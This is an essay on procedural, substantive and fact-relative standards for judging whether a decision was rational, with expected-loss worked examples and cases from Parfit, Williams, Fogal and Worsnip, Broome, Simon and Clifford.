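# Procedural and substantive standards for judging whether a decision was rational

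## Judging a decision by beliefs, by evidence or by facts

A decision was rational by the procedural standard if it made sense given the decider's own beliefs and aims. It was rational by the substantive standard if it made sense given what the evidence supported, whatever the decider believed. More descriptive names for these standards are "belief-relative" and "evidence-relative". Philosophers usually add a fact-relative standard, which judges a decision by how things really were, whether or not anyone could have known.

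People usually don't need to choose between these standards, because most people believe roughly what their evidence supports, act on those beliefs, and turn out to be about right. The procedural and substantive verdicts differ when someone acts sensibly on a belief that the evidence doesn't support, or does what the evidence supports against their own beliefs. Courts face such cases when a company director or a police officer has acted on a mistaken belief, and researchers face them when auditing the decisions of AI systems.

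In *Rationality and Reasons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that you falsely believe your hotel is on fire. Jumping into the canal may then be rational, although you have no reason to jump. In another case, you do not know that a dangerous treatment would save your life. Parfit holds that taking the treatment would be irrational, though it is what you have most reason to do. He thus ties the word "rational" to beliefs and the word "reason" to facts. The examples do not specify what evidence you have. In the hotel, you might have heard an alarm in the corridor or woken from a dream about fire, and most people would judge the two jumps differently.

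Parfit's later book *On What Matters* fills that gap by distinguishing several senses of "wrong", which an article in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates with stolen candy. An adult takes candy from a baby for amusement and throws it in the dirt, unaware that it contains poison. The theft is wrong in the belief-relative sense, because it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the thief's beliefs about the situation were true. It is not wrong in the fact-relative sense, because it saves the child's life. If a kinder adult lets the baby keep the candy, that act is wrong in the fact-relative sense but not in the belief-relative sense. Suppose the kinder adult had noticed that the candy was marked as poisonous to infants but failed to draw the conclusion. Leaving it with the baby would then also be wrong in the evidence-relative sense, because it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the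 adult believed what the label gives decisive reason to believe and that belief were true.

Many discussions use only the words "objective" and "subjective". Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, recommend dropping both, because some philosophers use "subjective" to mean dependent on the decider's beliefs and others to mean dependent on the decider's evidence. They argue that substantive rationality, by which they mean being reasonable, should be judged by the person's evidence. A fact-relative standard would make people irrational for missing things they could not possibly have known, and would require a rational person to believe all the truths and nothing else. Under a belief-relative standard, anyone who thinks their beliefs fit the evidence would count as reasonable, however wrong they were about the fit. Fogal and Worsnip treat structural rationality, which is coherence among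 a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences, separately.

### Credence and expected loss

Parfit's definitions work best for beliefs that a person either has or lacks. They are harder to apply to a doctor who thinks that a patient is probably well but might be ill. If the belief that the patient is well were true, treatment would be a waste, yet the doctor's remaining doubt may be reason enough to treat. To account for this doubt, the standards have to use numbers, such as the probability that the patient is ill.

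A credence is how confident someone is that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. On the Bayesian view, which James Joyce sets out in a chapter of Mele and Rawling's *Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (2004), rational credences obey the laws of probability. A doctor with a credence of 0.1 that a patient is ill should therefore have a credence of 0.9 that the patient is not ill.

The probability that the evidence supports can differ from anyone's credence and from the chances in the world. Gilbert Harman, in another chapter of the handbook, gives the example of a six-sided die that looks normal but is built so that the chance of landing on four is 0.8. The evidence supports a probability of only 1/6 that the next roll is a four. A gambler who bets against a four at even odds therefore makes a good bet given the evidence, but a bad one given how the die is built.

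The worked example below gives the probability that the evidence supports, but in real disputes much of the work is determining that probability. The parties may also disagree about whether to count only the evidence the decider had when deciding (possessed evidence) or also evidence the decider lacked but could have obtained (obtainable evidence).

The expected loss of an option is its average loss, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Expected gain is calculated the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry includes the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Its expected gain is half of €20 minus half of €10, or €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected gain falls to zero.

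Any single decision has only one outcome, and the usual reason given for caring about an average anyway is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It assumes that a person can rank all the gambles before them consistently, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse to them than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses their order. The person's preferences then match a ranking by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so minimising expected loss is the same rule. Several rival theories drop the condition about mixing. That dispute mostly doesn't matter here, because the procedural and substantive standards differ over which probability goes into the rule, and one could draw the same contrast with another rule.

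### The standards as formulas

Let $L(a,s)$ be the loss from option $a$ when the state of the world is $s$. For any set of probabilities $p$, the expected loss of the option is

$$E_p(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s).$$

Write $c$ for the decider's credences, $e$ for the probabilities that the evidence supports, and $s^*$ for the true state. Then the best option is:

- under the procedural standard, the one with the lowest $E_c(a)$;
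- under the substantive standard, the one with the lowest $E_e(a)$;
- under the fact-relative standard, the one with the lowest $L(a,s^*)$.

All the standards use the same loss function $L$, which is the decider's own, so none of them, as stated here, is a test of the decider's aims.

We can also measure how large a failure is by its excess loss, which is the expected loss of the chosen option minus that of the best option, and is zero for a choice that passes.

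Put this way, the standards look like one rule with different inputs. The Philosophers' Magazine article rejects a similar account of "wrong", in which it is a single concept that speakers relativise to all the facts, to the agent's beliefs or to the evidence available to her. That account would be tidier than Parfit's list of separate senses, but the article objects that "Given only that she promised, she ought to do it" seems to describe a world that contains a promise and nothing else that matters. No such world is possible, because the promise was either forced or not, and either fact would bear on whether it binds.

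This is a fair objection to the phrase "given only", but it has less force against the formulas. They account for what the decider does not know by assigning a probability to each possibility, including both forced and free promises, and the loss function covers each of them. This requires someone to supply a complete list of states and a loss for every one, which is hard outside textbook cases.

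### Three deciders and one patient

Suppose that treating a patient means a loss of 20 whether or not the patient is ill, leaving an ill patient untreated means a loss of 100, and leaving a healthy patient untreated means no loss. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected loss is 20 with treatment and $100p$ without it, so treatment is better when $p$ exceeds 0.2.

Medicine has a general version of this calculation. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived for the probability above which a doctor should treat:

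$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}.$$

Here $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who does not. In the example, $B$ is 100 − 20 = 80 and $H$ is 20, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, as before.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that the patient is ill. The expected loss given this evidence is 20 for treating and 50 for not treating. Three decision-makers face this choice.

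| Decider | Credence in illness | Choice | Excess loss by own credence | Excess loss by the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | does not treat | 0 | 30 |
| B | 0.5 | does not treat | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0.1 | treats | 10 | 0 |

A has a credence of 0.1 in illness, which gives not treating an expected loss of 10, against 20 for treating. A's decision not to treat is therefore sensible given A's beliefs, but not given the evidence. B has the credence that the evidence supports and still does not treat, so B loses an expected 30 whether judged by B's beliefs or by the evidence. C shares A's low credence but treats anyway, perhaps out of habit. Treating is the right choice given the evidence, though by C's own beliefs it adds 10 to the expected loss.

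An observer who saw only the choices and the evidence would rate A and B alike, and C above both. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the substantive standard alone, because A, B and C have different faults. A's fault lies in the belief, and better information about the patient would probably correct it. B already has the right belief, so more information of the same kind would not help. C gets the right answer because two faults cancel, and with a different patient they might not. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines the same diagnostic problem in a language model that moves around a simulated grid, where a bad move can come from a wrong belief about the grid, a bad preference among its squares, or a failure to act on the model's own beliefs and preferences. Relying on the procedural standard alone is also a problem, since it passes A, whose patient has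 an even chance of going without treatment for a real illness.

By the fact-relative standard, if the patient is ill, A and B lose 80 more than they needed to and C loses nothing extra. If the patient is well, A and B lose nothing extra and C loses 20 more than necessary. So B, who fails both of the other standards, has an even chance of meeting this one. Averaged over the evidence, the fact-relative excess is 40 for not treating and 10 for treating, and the difference is again 30. The 10 common to both figures is the expected loss from not knowing whether the patient is ill, which even someone who handles the evidence perfectly has to expect. It seems odd to count that 10 against anyone's rationality, which is a point in favour of the evidence-relative measure.

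### When a wrong belief changes nothing

An error in a credence changes the choice only when the credence and the probability supported by the evidence lie on opposite sides of the threshold. A's error does this, because A's credence is 0.1 and the evidence supports 0.5. A doctor with a credence of 0.9 is wrong by just as much but still treats the patient, so the excess loss by the evidence is zero. The same is true of a doctor with a credence of 0.25.

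For deciders who act on their own credences, the excess loss by the evidence is zero if $c$ and $e$ are on the same side of 0.2, and $|100e - 20|$ if they are on opposite sides. In the second case, the amount does not depend on the decider's credence. With the evidence at 0.5, a doctor whose credence is 0.19 and a doctor whose credence is 0.01 both have an excess loss of 30, though the second doctor's credence is much further from the evidence. With the evidence at 0.22, both have an excess loss of only 2.

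Passing the substantive standard is therefore weak evidence of good judgement about the facts. The doctor with a credence of 0.9 has badly misread the case, but with these stakes the error does not show in the decision. Assessing the belief requires examining it directly rather than inferring its quality from the decision.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the idea to the decision whether to run a diagnostic test. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The reasoning is similar to the point about mistaken beliefs, because a test result that leaves the probability on the same side of the treatment threshold does not change what the doctor should do, however accurate it is.

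The threshold also depends on what the decider cares about. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease. If a patient minds the harms of treatment three times as much, the harm of treatment in effect counts as 60 and the threshold rises to 0.6. The evidence still supports a probability of 0.5, but this is now below the threshold, so it favours not treating the patient. If A, B and C decide on that patient's behalf and adopt the patient's weights, A and B pass both standards and C fails both, although neither their beliefs nor the evidence has changed.

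### Other meanings of "procedural" and "substantive"

Below, "procedural" means belief-relative and "substantive" means evidence-relative, except in sentences about another author's usage. Two well-known bodies of work use these terms differently.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the two terms to distinguish economics from psychology. Economists, in Simon's account, care about substantive rationality, which is behaviour that suits the actor's goals under the conditions the actor faces. Once the goals are given, which behaviour is rational depends only on the environment. Psychologists care about procedural rationality, which is behaviour that is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Simon's example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Given the prices and nutritional contents of the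 foods, there is one substantively rational answer, and the procedural question is how to find it.

The contrast between procedural and substantive standards matters most when nobody can find the best answer. In the travelling salesman problem, a shortest route through the cities exists, but as cities are added, there are soon too many routes for any computer to check. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions. Expert chess players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before making a move, and they stop searching when they find one that is good enough. Thorstad (2022) similarly distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people inquire, from substantive rationality, which concerns the attitudes they hold.

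Simon's procedural rationality depends on the quality of the decider's thinking, unlike the belief-relative standard. Decider A meets the belief-relative standard whether the credence of 0.1 came from an hour with the patient's records or from a hunch, a difference that would be crucial for Simon. Simon's substantive rationality is closer to the fact-relative standard than to the evidence-relative one, because it depends on the actual environment.

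An experiment that Simon reports shows how much the verdicts can differ. Subjects see a random sequence in which one symbol appears 70% of the time and another 30%, and they earn rewards for predicting the next symbol. Always naming the common symbol would be right 70% of the time, but subjects almost never do that. They name each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). According to Simon, they act as though the sequence had a pattern and try to extend it. If they believe in a pattern, their guesses may pass the belief-relative standard. Whether they pass the evidence-relative standard depends on whether the sequence so far supported a pattern. Simon's procedural verdict depends on whether looking for patterns is a sensible way to approach the task.

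Brad Hooker and Bart Streumer, in their chapter of Mele and Rawling's handbook, use "procedural" and "substantive" for a dispute about desires. Their character Jack has a disease that will kill him in thirty years unless he now takes a medicine that would cure him without side effects. Jack knows all this but has no desire to take it. The philosophers they call proceduralists hold that Jack is open to rational criticism only if he could reach the desire by reasoning from beliefs and desires he already has. He might, for instance, want to marry next year and believe that he cannot do so without the medicine. Substantivists hold that Jack is open to rational criticism even if he could not reach the desire in this way.

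Substantivists argue mainly from examples. Elizabeth Anscombe described a person who wants a saucer of mud for no purpose beyond having it, and Parfit described someone who cares what happens to them on every future day except Tuesdays. These desires seem irrational even in people who know all the facts and reason without error. On the proceduralist side, Bernard Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that it can do so only if the person could come to be moved by it through deliberation from their existing motives. Hooker and Streumer end by noting the advantages of T. M. Scanlon's mixed view, which combines proceduralism about rationality with substantivism about reasons.

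Jack's beliefs match both the evidence and the facts, so the three standards in the formulas must give the same verdict on him. Those standards take his aims as given, while proceduralists and substantivists disagree about his aims. A theory can be procedural about desires and still judge acts by something close to the fact-relative standard. Hooker and Streumer class Richard Brandt as a proceduralist because his theory starts from whatever desires people have and does not require any particular ones. But Brandt counts only the desires that would survive full empirical information. Someone who avoids apples because they falsely believe that apples cause illness might want to eat them after learning the truth, and for Brandt that corrected desire determines what it is rational to do.

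## A glass of petrol taken for gin: reasonable and unreasonable false beliefs

Someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), Bernard Williams asked whether this person has a reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it. He found it natural to say no, the person only thinks there is a reason. The false belief would explain the drinking in the same way as a true one, but Williams refused to conclude from this that the person had a reason. He thought that talk of reasons concerns a person's rationality as well as the explanation of what they did.

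On Williams's account, a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act will satisfy it. When someone who wants gin mistakes a bottle of petrol for it, his desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking it won't satisfy his desire for gin, so neither desire gives him a reason to drink. If he drinks, he is still acting rationally "relative to his false belief".

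Parfit separates reasons from rationality in the same way with an example about a snake, quoted in Kiesewetter's *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* (2012). You believe that you can save your life only by running away from a poisonous snake, but only standing still will save you. Parfit holds that standing still would be irrational given your belief, although you have no reason to run and a decisive reason not to. Neither example specifies what evidence the false belief is based on, and nor does Parfit's hotel example.

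### The bar and the garage

Fogal and Worsnip split Williams's case into two versions to supply the evidence it leaves out. In one, you order a gin and tonic in a bar, and the barman serves you petrol that looks and smells like gin and tonic. In the other, the glass is in a car mechanic's garage and the liquid looks and smells like petrol, but you still believe it is gin and tonic. Your belief is false in both versions, but your evidence justifies it only in the bar.

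| Standard | Disguised petrol in the bar | Obvious petrol in the garage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-relative | Refrain | Refrain |
| Evidence-relative (substantive) | Drink | Refrain |
| Belief-relative (procedural) | Drink | Drink |

The fact-relative verdict is to refrain in both places, because both glasses contain petrol, which would harm you whatever it looked like. The belief-relative verdict is to drink in both places, because you want a gin and tonic and believe that you have one. The smell in the garage would change this verdict only if it changed your belief. The evidence-relative verdict is to drink in the bar, where the look, the smell and the barman's response to your order all indicate gin and tonic, and to refrain in the garage, where everything indicates petrol. Courts draw a similar distinction when they ask whether a mistaken belief was merely honest or also reasonable.

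The table assumes that if your evidence justifies believing that the glass contains gin, it also supports drinking. This seems right for the bar as described, but not in general. Suppose that drinking petrol means a loss of 1,000, refusing a real gin and tonic means a loss of 1, and the other outcomes involve no loss. If the probability of petrol is $p$, the expected loss is $1000p$ for drinking and $1-p$ for refusing, so drinking is better only when $p$ is below 1/1001.

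If the drink in the bar had a faint chemical smell that raised the probability of petrol to 1%, many people would say that you were still justified in believing it was gin. But drinking it would have an expected loss of 10, against 0.99 for refusing, so you should send it back. The same applies in the belief-relative row, where someone whose credence in gin is only 0.99 believes, in the everyday sense, that the glass contains gin, but would still fail the procedural standard by drinking.

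### Why evidence can't be everything you believe

The difference between the bar and the garage would disappear if your evidence included everything you believe. In the garage, your belief that the glass contains gin would then count as evidence that it does, and no smell could outweigh evidence that entails the conclusion.

Fogal and Worsnip illustrate the point with George, who believes without justification that Barack Obama is a Muslim and that all Muslims are terrorists. If all of George's beliefs were evidence, he would have extremely strong evidence that Obama is a terrorist, a result they call obscene. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* entry (2023), drawing on the philosopher John Broome, explains that if beliefs could make whatever they entail reasonable, any belief could make itself reasonable, because every proposition entails itself.

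This argument does not rule out counting well-founded beliefs as part of a person's evidence. Fogal and Worsnip do not offer a theory of which beliefs and experiences to include, but rely on clear cases such as the garage to show that the distinction is real. In less clear cases, settling a dispute about whether a decision met the substantive standard may require such a theory.

### Two men who think they are Superman

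In the garage, your attitudes fit together. You want gin, believe that the glass contains it and intend to drink it. Fogal and Worsnip use two brothers to distinguish a failing like this from incoherence. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but after several failed attempts he also believes that he can't fly. Tim shares the first two beliefs but believes that he can fly.

One of Tom's beliefs, that he is Superman, goes against his evidence. His evidence supports his belief that he can't fly, but holding it makes him irrational in a further way, because his beliefs can't all be true. Tim's beliefs are consistent, but two of them go against his evidence. So Tim follows his evidence less well than Tom but is more coherent. Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality, and that we need both to describe the brothers.

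For the argument to work, it is enough that Tom has a fault that Tim lacks, and that Tom acquired it by adding a belief that his evidence supports. The argument does not also have to show that Tim's second unsupported belief makes him less reasonable. One might doubt that it does, because if he inferred it correctly from the first, it looks like the same mistake counted twice.

An observer can detect incoherence, unlike disregard of evidence, without knowing what evidence the person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief is the bad one, and someone with no political views may have no opinion, but all of them can see that Ravi shouldn't hold both. To judge whether either belief is reasonable, they would have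 to assess Ravi's evidence.

Fogal and Worsnip also apply the distinction to aims. Their example is Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, although this gives her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose and takes time from better things. They consider the intention itself unreasonable. If Talia knows that she must keep track of her count but can't be bothered to, she is also incoherent. Their "substantive rationality" therefore covers more than the substantive standard used here, which takes Talia's aim as given and applies only to how she pursues it.

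### Coherent minds and belief-relative reasons

Suppose that Tim steps off a roof to fly to work. He passes the procedural standard, since by his own beliefs this is a quick and safe way to travel. Tom is harder to judge because the procedural standard needs a consistent set of beliefs to work from, and his beliefs conflict. If we go by his belief that he can't fly, stepping off would be suicidal, but his other beliefs imply that he would be fine.

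Belief-relative reasons are, roughly, the reasons a person would have if their beliefs were true. Fogal and Worsnip argue that structural rationality is not simply a matter of responding to these reasons. If it were, responding to them would line up with the procedural standard, just as following one's evidence lines up with the substantive one. Their main objection is that people can be incoherent without any belief being involved. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has incoherent preferences, but none of these preferences is a belief, so none supplies a belief-relative reason to give up the others. The same holds for someone who intends to do something and also intends not to do it.

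Credences raise a similar problem. It is incoherent to have a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation, because the two should add up to 1. One could try to widen belief-relative reasons to include reasons that come from credences and other attitudes, but those who believe in such reasons usually say that the reason is the content of the belief. If you believe that it is raining, your reason to take an umbrella is that it is raining. A credence of 0.6 in rain does not seem to give you that reason, and it is unclear what other content could serve as one.

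Suppose the doctor in the earlier example has a credence of 0.6 that the patient is ill and 0.5 that the patient is well. If we still apply the formula, treating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 22, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60. A doctor who treats has chosen the best option by their own credences, even though those credences are incoherent. The incoherence would affect the decision only if the numbers were closer to the threshold.

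Fogal and Worsnip have another argument, based on Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought not to help Jim escape from slavery but intends to help him. Huck's belief-relative reasons support dropping the intention. On the wide-scope view, coherence requires only that Huck not combine this belief with this intention, so he could equally well drop the belief. On the rival narrow-scope view, Huck has to give up the intention, given his belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of the narrow-scope view think it is more rational to form an intention because of a belief about what one ought to do than to abandon such a belief merely because one doesn't intend to act on it. The argument from Huck therefore won't persuade everyone. The argument from cyclical preferences doesn't depend on this dispute, and it seems sufficient to me.

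### One kind of rationality or two

Broome thinks that rationality is just coherence. In *Rationality versus normativity* (2021), he starts from the idea that rationality is a property of the mind, so two people whose minds are otherwise alike must be equally rational. A person who intends to drink from a glass is therefore equally rational whether it contains petrol or gin, as long as the difference doesn't register in her mind. This is a good argument against the fact-relative standard, but a much weaker one against the evidence-relative standard, because the smell in the garage does register in the drinker's mind.

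Broome's other argument, in *Reasons and rationality*, is about ordinary English. He imagines that you ought to turn left, but strong, misleading evidence has convinced you that you ought to turn right. If "rational" meant doing what you have most reason to do, turning left would be rational, which he thinks only a philosopher would say. Fogal and Worsnip answer that this is a problem only if the reasons are fact-relative. If the reasons depend on your evidence, you should turn right, as common sense suggests. They also point out that when Broome describes a case of this kind, he says the false belief is not irrational, since good evidence supports it, and so uses "rational" in the sense he calls an invention of philosophers.

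Fogal and Worsnip have the stronger argument about usage, since people call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs are consistent. But this dispute matters less than one might expect, because Broome can agree that the drinker in the garage ought not to believe that the glass contains gin, yet decline to call the belief irrational.

Ralph Wedgwood also ties rationality to the mind, but understands coherence more broadly. Melis, in *How many normative notions of rationality?*, describes it as a demand that a person's thinking fit the mental states and events in their mind at the time. Smelling the petrol is one of these events, so the drinker in the garage is incoherent after all. For Wedgwood, then, there is no real difference between the two kinds of rationality.

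Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example of two people who, in August 2020, each have a credence of 0.95 that Joe Biden will be the next US president. Suppose the evidence doesn't support a credence that high. One person has overestimated the strength of the evidence. The other correctly judges that the evidence doesn't support 0.95 but adopts that credence anyway. We can call both incoherent, but we'd then need new words for the difference between them. The difference matters in practice, since a lesson in reading polls might help the first person but wouldn't help the second.

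Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord instead explain rationality as responding to reasons accessible to the person. For Kiesewetter, these are the reasons that the person's evidence makes available. For Lord, they are the reasons that the person possesses, which requires being in a position to know them. Both explain why incoherence is irrational by arguing that incoherent attitudes always include at least one that the person's reasons don't sufficiently support. For instance, your evidence can't adequately support both a claim and its negation, so if you believe both, at least one of those beliefs lacks adequate support.

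The usual objection is that attitudes can each be permissible and still be incoherent together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your reasons allow you to go to the supermarket but don't require it, and you would have to get on your bike to go. You intend to go, believe that you must get on your bike, and don't intend to get on it. Each of these seems permissible by itself, but the combination is incoherent. Lord suggests that once you intend to go, you have reason to take the necessary means. Kiesewetter suggests that keeping an intention you won't carry out risks wasting resources. Whether the objection also applies to credences depends on whether the same evidence can permit more than one credence.

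Fogal and Worsnip argue that the guarantee wouldn't be enough even if it held. Tom's only unsupported belief is that he is Superman, so on a theory that counts unsupported attitudes, Tom has one fault and Tim has two, and Tim can't be counted as doing better in any respect. A defender could answer that having attitudes that guarantee a failure is itself a fault, which Tom has and Tim lacks. Fogal and Worsnip accept that this would explain the brothers, but point out that it amounts to recognising two kinds of irrationality and defining one in terms of the other. The two sides would then give Tom and Tim the same pair of verdicts and disagree only about whether that definition works.

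A theory based on reasons also has to explain why deceived people can be as rational as anyone else. In *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, Kiesewetter describes two detectives with identical minds, to both of whom it seems that someone has disappeared behind a tree. Only one is right, so only that detective has the fact that someone disappeared there as a reason to believe that the murderer is behind the tree. Kiesewetter answers that the appearance itself provides a reason when the fact is missing. *Rationality and Supervenience* (2020) argues, in limited defence of theories based on reasons, that Broome has not shown that they must count someone deceived by a demon about everything as less rational than an undeceived person with a matching mind.

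Another option is to weigh beliefs and evidence on one scale. Mark Schroeder has proposed that a person's reasons include the contents of both their beliefs and their perceptual experiences. In the garage, your belief would then be a reason to drink and the smell a reason not to. Fogal and Worsnip object that you would be irrational in one sense to drink, given the smell, and irrational in another sense not to drink, given your belief and your desire for gin. If one reason outweighs the other, we can make only one of these criticisms, and if neither outweighs the other, we can make neither. This is a good reason to report the procedural and substantive verdicts separately instead of averaging them.

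Having two kinds of rationality raises the question of why anyone should care about coherence for its own sake, since Tim's coherence leads him onto the roof. Kiesewetter objects that Broome's theory leaves it unclear why calling someone irrational is a criticism. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) suggests that coherence may have no importance in isolation, but that it plays an important part in theories of rationality and justification alongside other requirements, such as responding to evidence. This fits the brothers quite well, because coherence would help Tom a great deal if he achieved it by giving up the belief that he is Superman.

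### Can people follow evidence they have misread?

A defender of the procedural standard can say that people can reason only from what they believe. The drinker in the garage can't reason from the premise that the glass contains petrol, because he or she doesn't believe it. Telling the drinker to do what the evidence supports wouldn't help either, since the drinker may think the evidence supports drinking. Broome adds that reasoning works the same way whatever its premises, so a person can reason as well from false beliefs as from true ones. To judge how well someone reasoned, we have to take their premises as given.

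This argument from guidance is a very strong objection to the fact-relative standard. In Parfit's mineshaft case, as Kiesewetter tells it, floodwater is rising and 100 miners are in either shaft A or shaft B, but you don't know which. If you flood one shaft, you are equally likely to save all the miners or kill them all. If you flood both, you save 90 for certain. The expected number of deaths is 50 for flooding one shaft and 10 for flooding both, so you should flood both. Yet you know that the best option given the facts is to flood whichever shaft is empty.

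Kiesewetter uses cases of this kind to make a further argument. If the facts settled what you ought to do, you would know that you ought not to flood both shafts. But it is irrational to intend to do what you believe you ought not to do, so you could then never rationally choose to flood both, even though that is the only responsible choice. Kiesewetter takes this to refute the idea that the facts settle what you ought to do.

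The mineshaft case doesn't help us choose between beliefs and evidence, though, because your beliefs about the miners match your evidence. Kiesewetter's 2012 article raises a doubt about beliefs that does bear on the choice. Parfit says that a false belief gives you only an apparent reason, meaning that you would have a reason if the belief were true. But you would also have reasons if a stranger's beliefs were true, and you can ignore those, so we need to explain why your own beliefs matter. One natural answer is that you can't decide without them. This explains why your beliefs determine what you do, but it doesn't show that acting on them is reasonable.

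Kiesewetter asks the same question about evidence, since Parfit defines the evidence-relative "ought" in a similar hypothetical way. According to a review of the 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter answers that the only reasons a person has are those their evidence makes available. On that view, you have no reason to refuse the disguised petrol in the bar, which is hard to accept for anyone who shares Williams's sense that you have no reason to drink it.

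The guidance argument also has a problem in the garage case. You can't find out where the miners are, but you can smell the petrol, and that smell could have guided you when you were forming your belief, before you considered drinking. And if being unable to see one's mistake were an excuse, it would excuse incoherence too. Broome holds that contradictory beliefs make a person less than fully rational even if that person sees nothing wrong with holding contradictory beliefs. It is difficult to be that strict about coherence and still excuse people for misreading their evidence when they can't tell that they have.

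Fogal and Worsnip make a related point about a committed flat-earther, who treats scientists' statements that the earth is round as evidence that it isn't. This person has no tendency to respond correctly to the evidence. Most of us think this makes the flat-earther more irrational, but if guidance were what mattered, it would be a complete excuse.

The guidance argument supports judging the drinker's reasoning by the drinker's beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are beyond criticism. A drinker who has lost their sense of smell is a different case, because they don't have the evidence of the liquid's smell. Someone who can smell the liquid but has never come across petrol is harder to classify.

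### Salmonella in the fish

Fogal and Worsnip discuss a case of this harder sort as a difficulty for their own view. Lois has ordered fish, and the waiter tells her it contains salmonella. A renowned food scientist once told her that salmonella is harmless to humans, so she eats the fish. Lois knows the fish contains salmonella, and that is a decisive reason not to eat it. If rationality means responding to the reasons in your evidence, she seems irrational. But she isn't, because she had good grounds for thinking salmonella was harmless.

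Lord responds that a reason bears on your rationality only if you know how to use it, which Lord takes to involve being disposed to do what the reason supports. Lois has no such disposition, so she is not irrational. Fogal and Worsnip show that this condition excuses far too many people. It implies that you can be irrational for failing to do something only if you were already disposed to do it, which would excuse the committed flat-earther. It would also excuse Lewis, who has been ill from spoiled food and knows that scientists consider some bacteria harmful, but eats the same fish in the belief that all bacteria are harmless because they are "natural".

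Lord replies that in realistic cases people nearly always have some disposition of the right kind. Fogal and Worsnip answer that Lois presumably has a weak disposition to avoid the fish, so if a very weak disposition is enough to make the flat-earther irrational, she would be irrational too.

Their own proposal is that single facts rarely support an action by themselves. The salmonella in the fish supports leaving it only together with the fact that salmonella is harmful, and neither fact is "the reason" more than the other. They compare Lois with Louise, who knows that salmonella is harmful but has no way of knowing that it is in her fish. Each woman lacks one of the facts she would need, so we can excuse both on the same grounds, without a special condition about knowing how to use reasons.

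This solves the problem of Lois but creates others, as Fogal and Worsnip acknowledge. If people were irrational only when they were in a position to know every fact that contributes to the case for an action, they would almost never count as irrational, because there may be a great many such facts. Even someone who knew all of them could reasonably believe that together they don't support the action. Fogal and Worsnip suggest that we may have to judge whether a person's evidence as a whole is enough to make ignoring it irrational. They also doubt that a theory of substantive rationality should start from individual reasons, and consider speaking instead of what a person has "most reason" to do.

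Broome, in *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, reaches a similar view of individual reasons with a different argument. He argues that people who want to base everything normative on reasons should start from there being reason for something, and that even this reduces to what people ought to do. Some philosophers now reply that individual reasons can still be fundamental if we think of them as the parts that make up the overall reason to act, though we can then no longer treat them as facts we could list and count.

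The expected-loss version of the substantive standard avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require us to identify which fact is the reason. Suppose falling ill means a loss of 100 and leaving the fish means a loss of 5, so eating is better when the probability of illness is below 0.05. Lois's evidence, which includes what both the scientist and the waiter told her, might support a probability of 0.01. Lewis's might support 0.5. Eating then has an expected loss of 1 for Lois and 50 for Lewis, so Lois passes and Lewis fails.

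The formula doesn't help with someone who knows all the facts but misjudges what they support. If a diner has the laboratory results for the fish and a respected statistician wrongly says they show it is safe, we can count that opinion as further evidence, which makes illness less probable on the diner's evidence. But if the diner works through the results without help and makes the same mistake, there is no testimony to count, and the diner fails the substantive standard even if the calculation was careful.

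## Clifford's shipowner: when an unreasonable belief turns out true

A belief can be true even if the evidence doesn't support it. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that people who act on such a belief deserve no credit for its truth. His example is a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old, poorly built ship that has often needed repairs. His doubts about the ship make him unhappy, and he thinks perhaps he ought to pay for an expensive overhaul. But he tells himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

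Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. He accepts that the belief was sincere, but says the owner "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He then supposes instead that the ship was sound and completed this voyage and many more safely. In his view this reduces the guilt "not one jot", because the owner had only avoided being found out.

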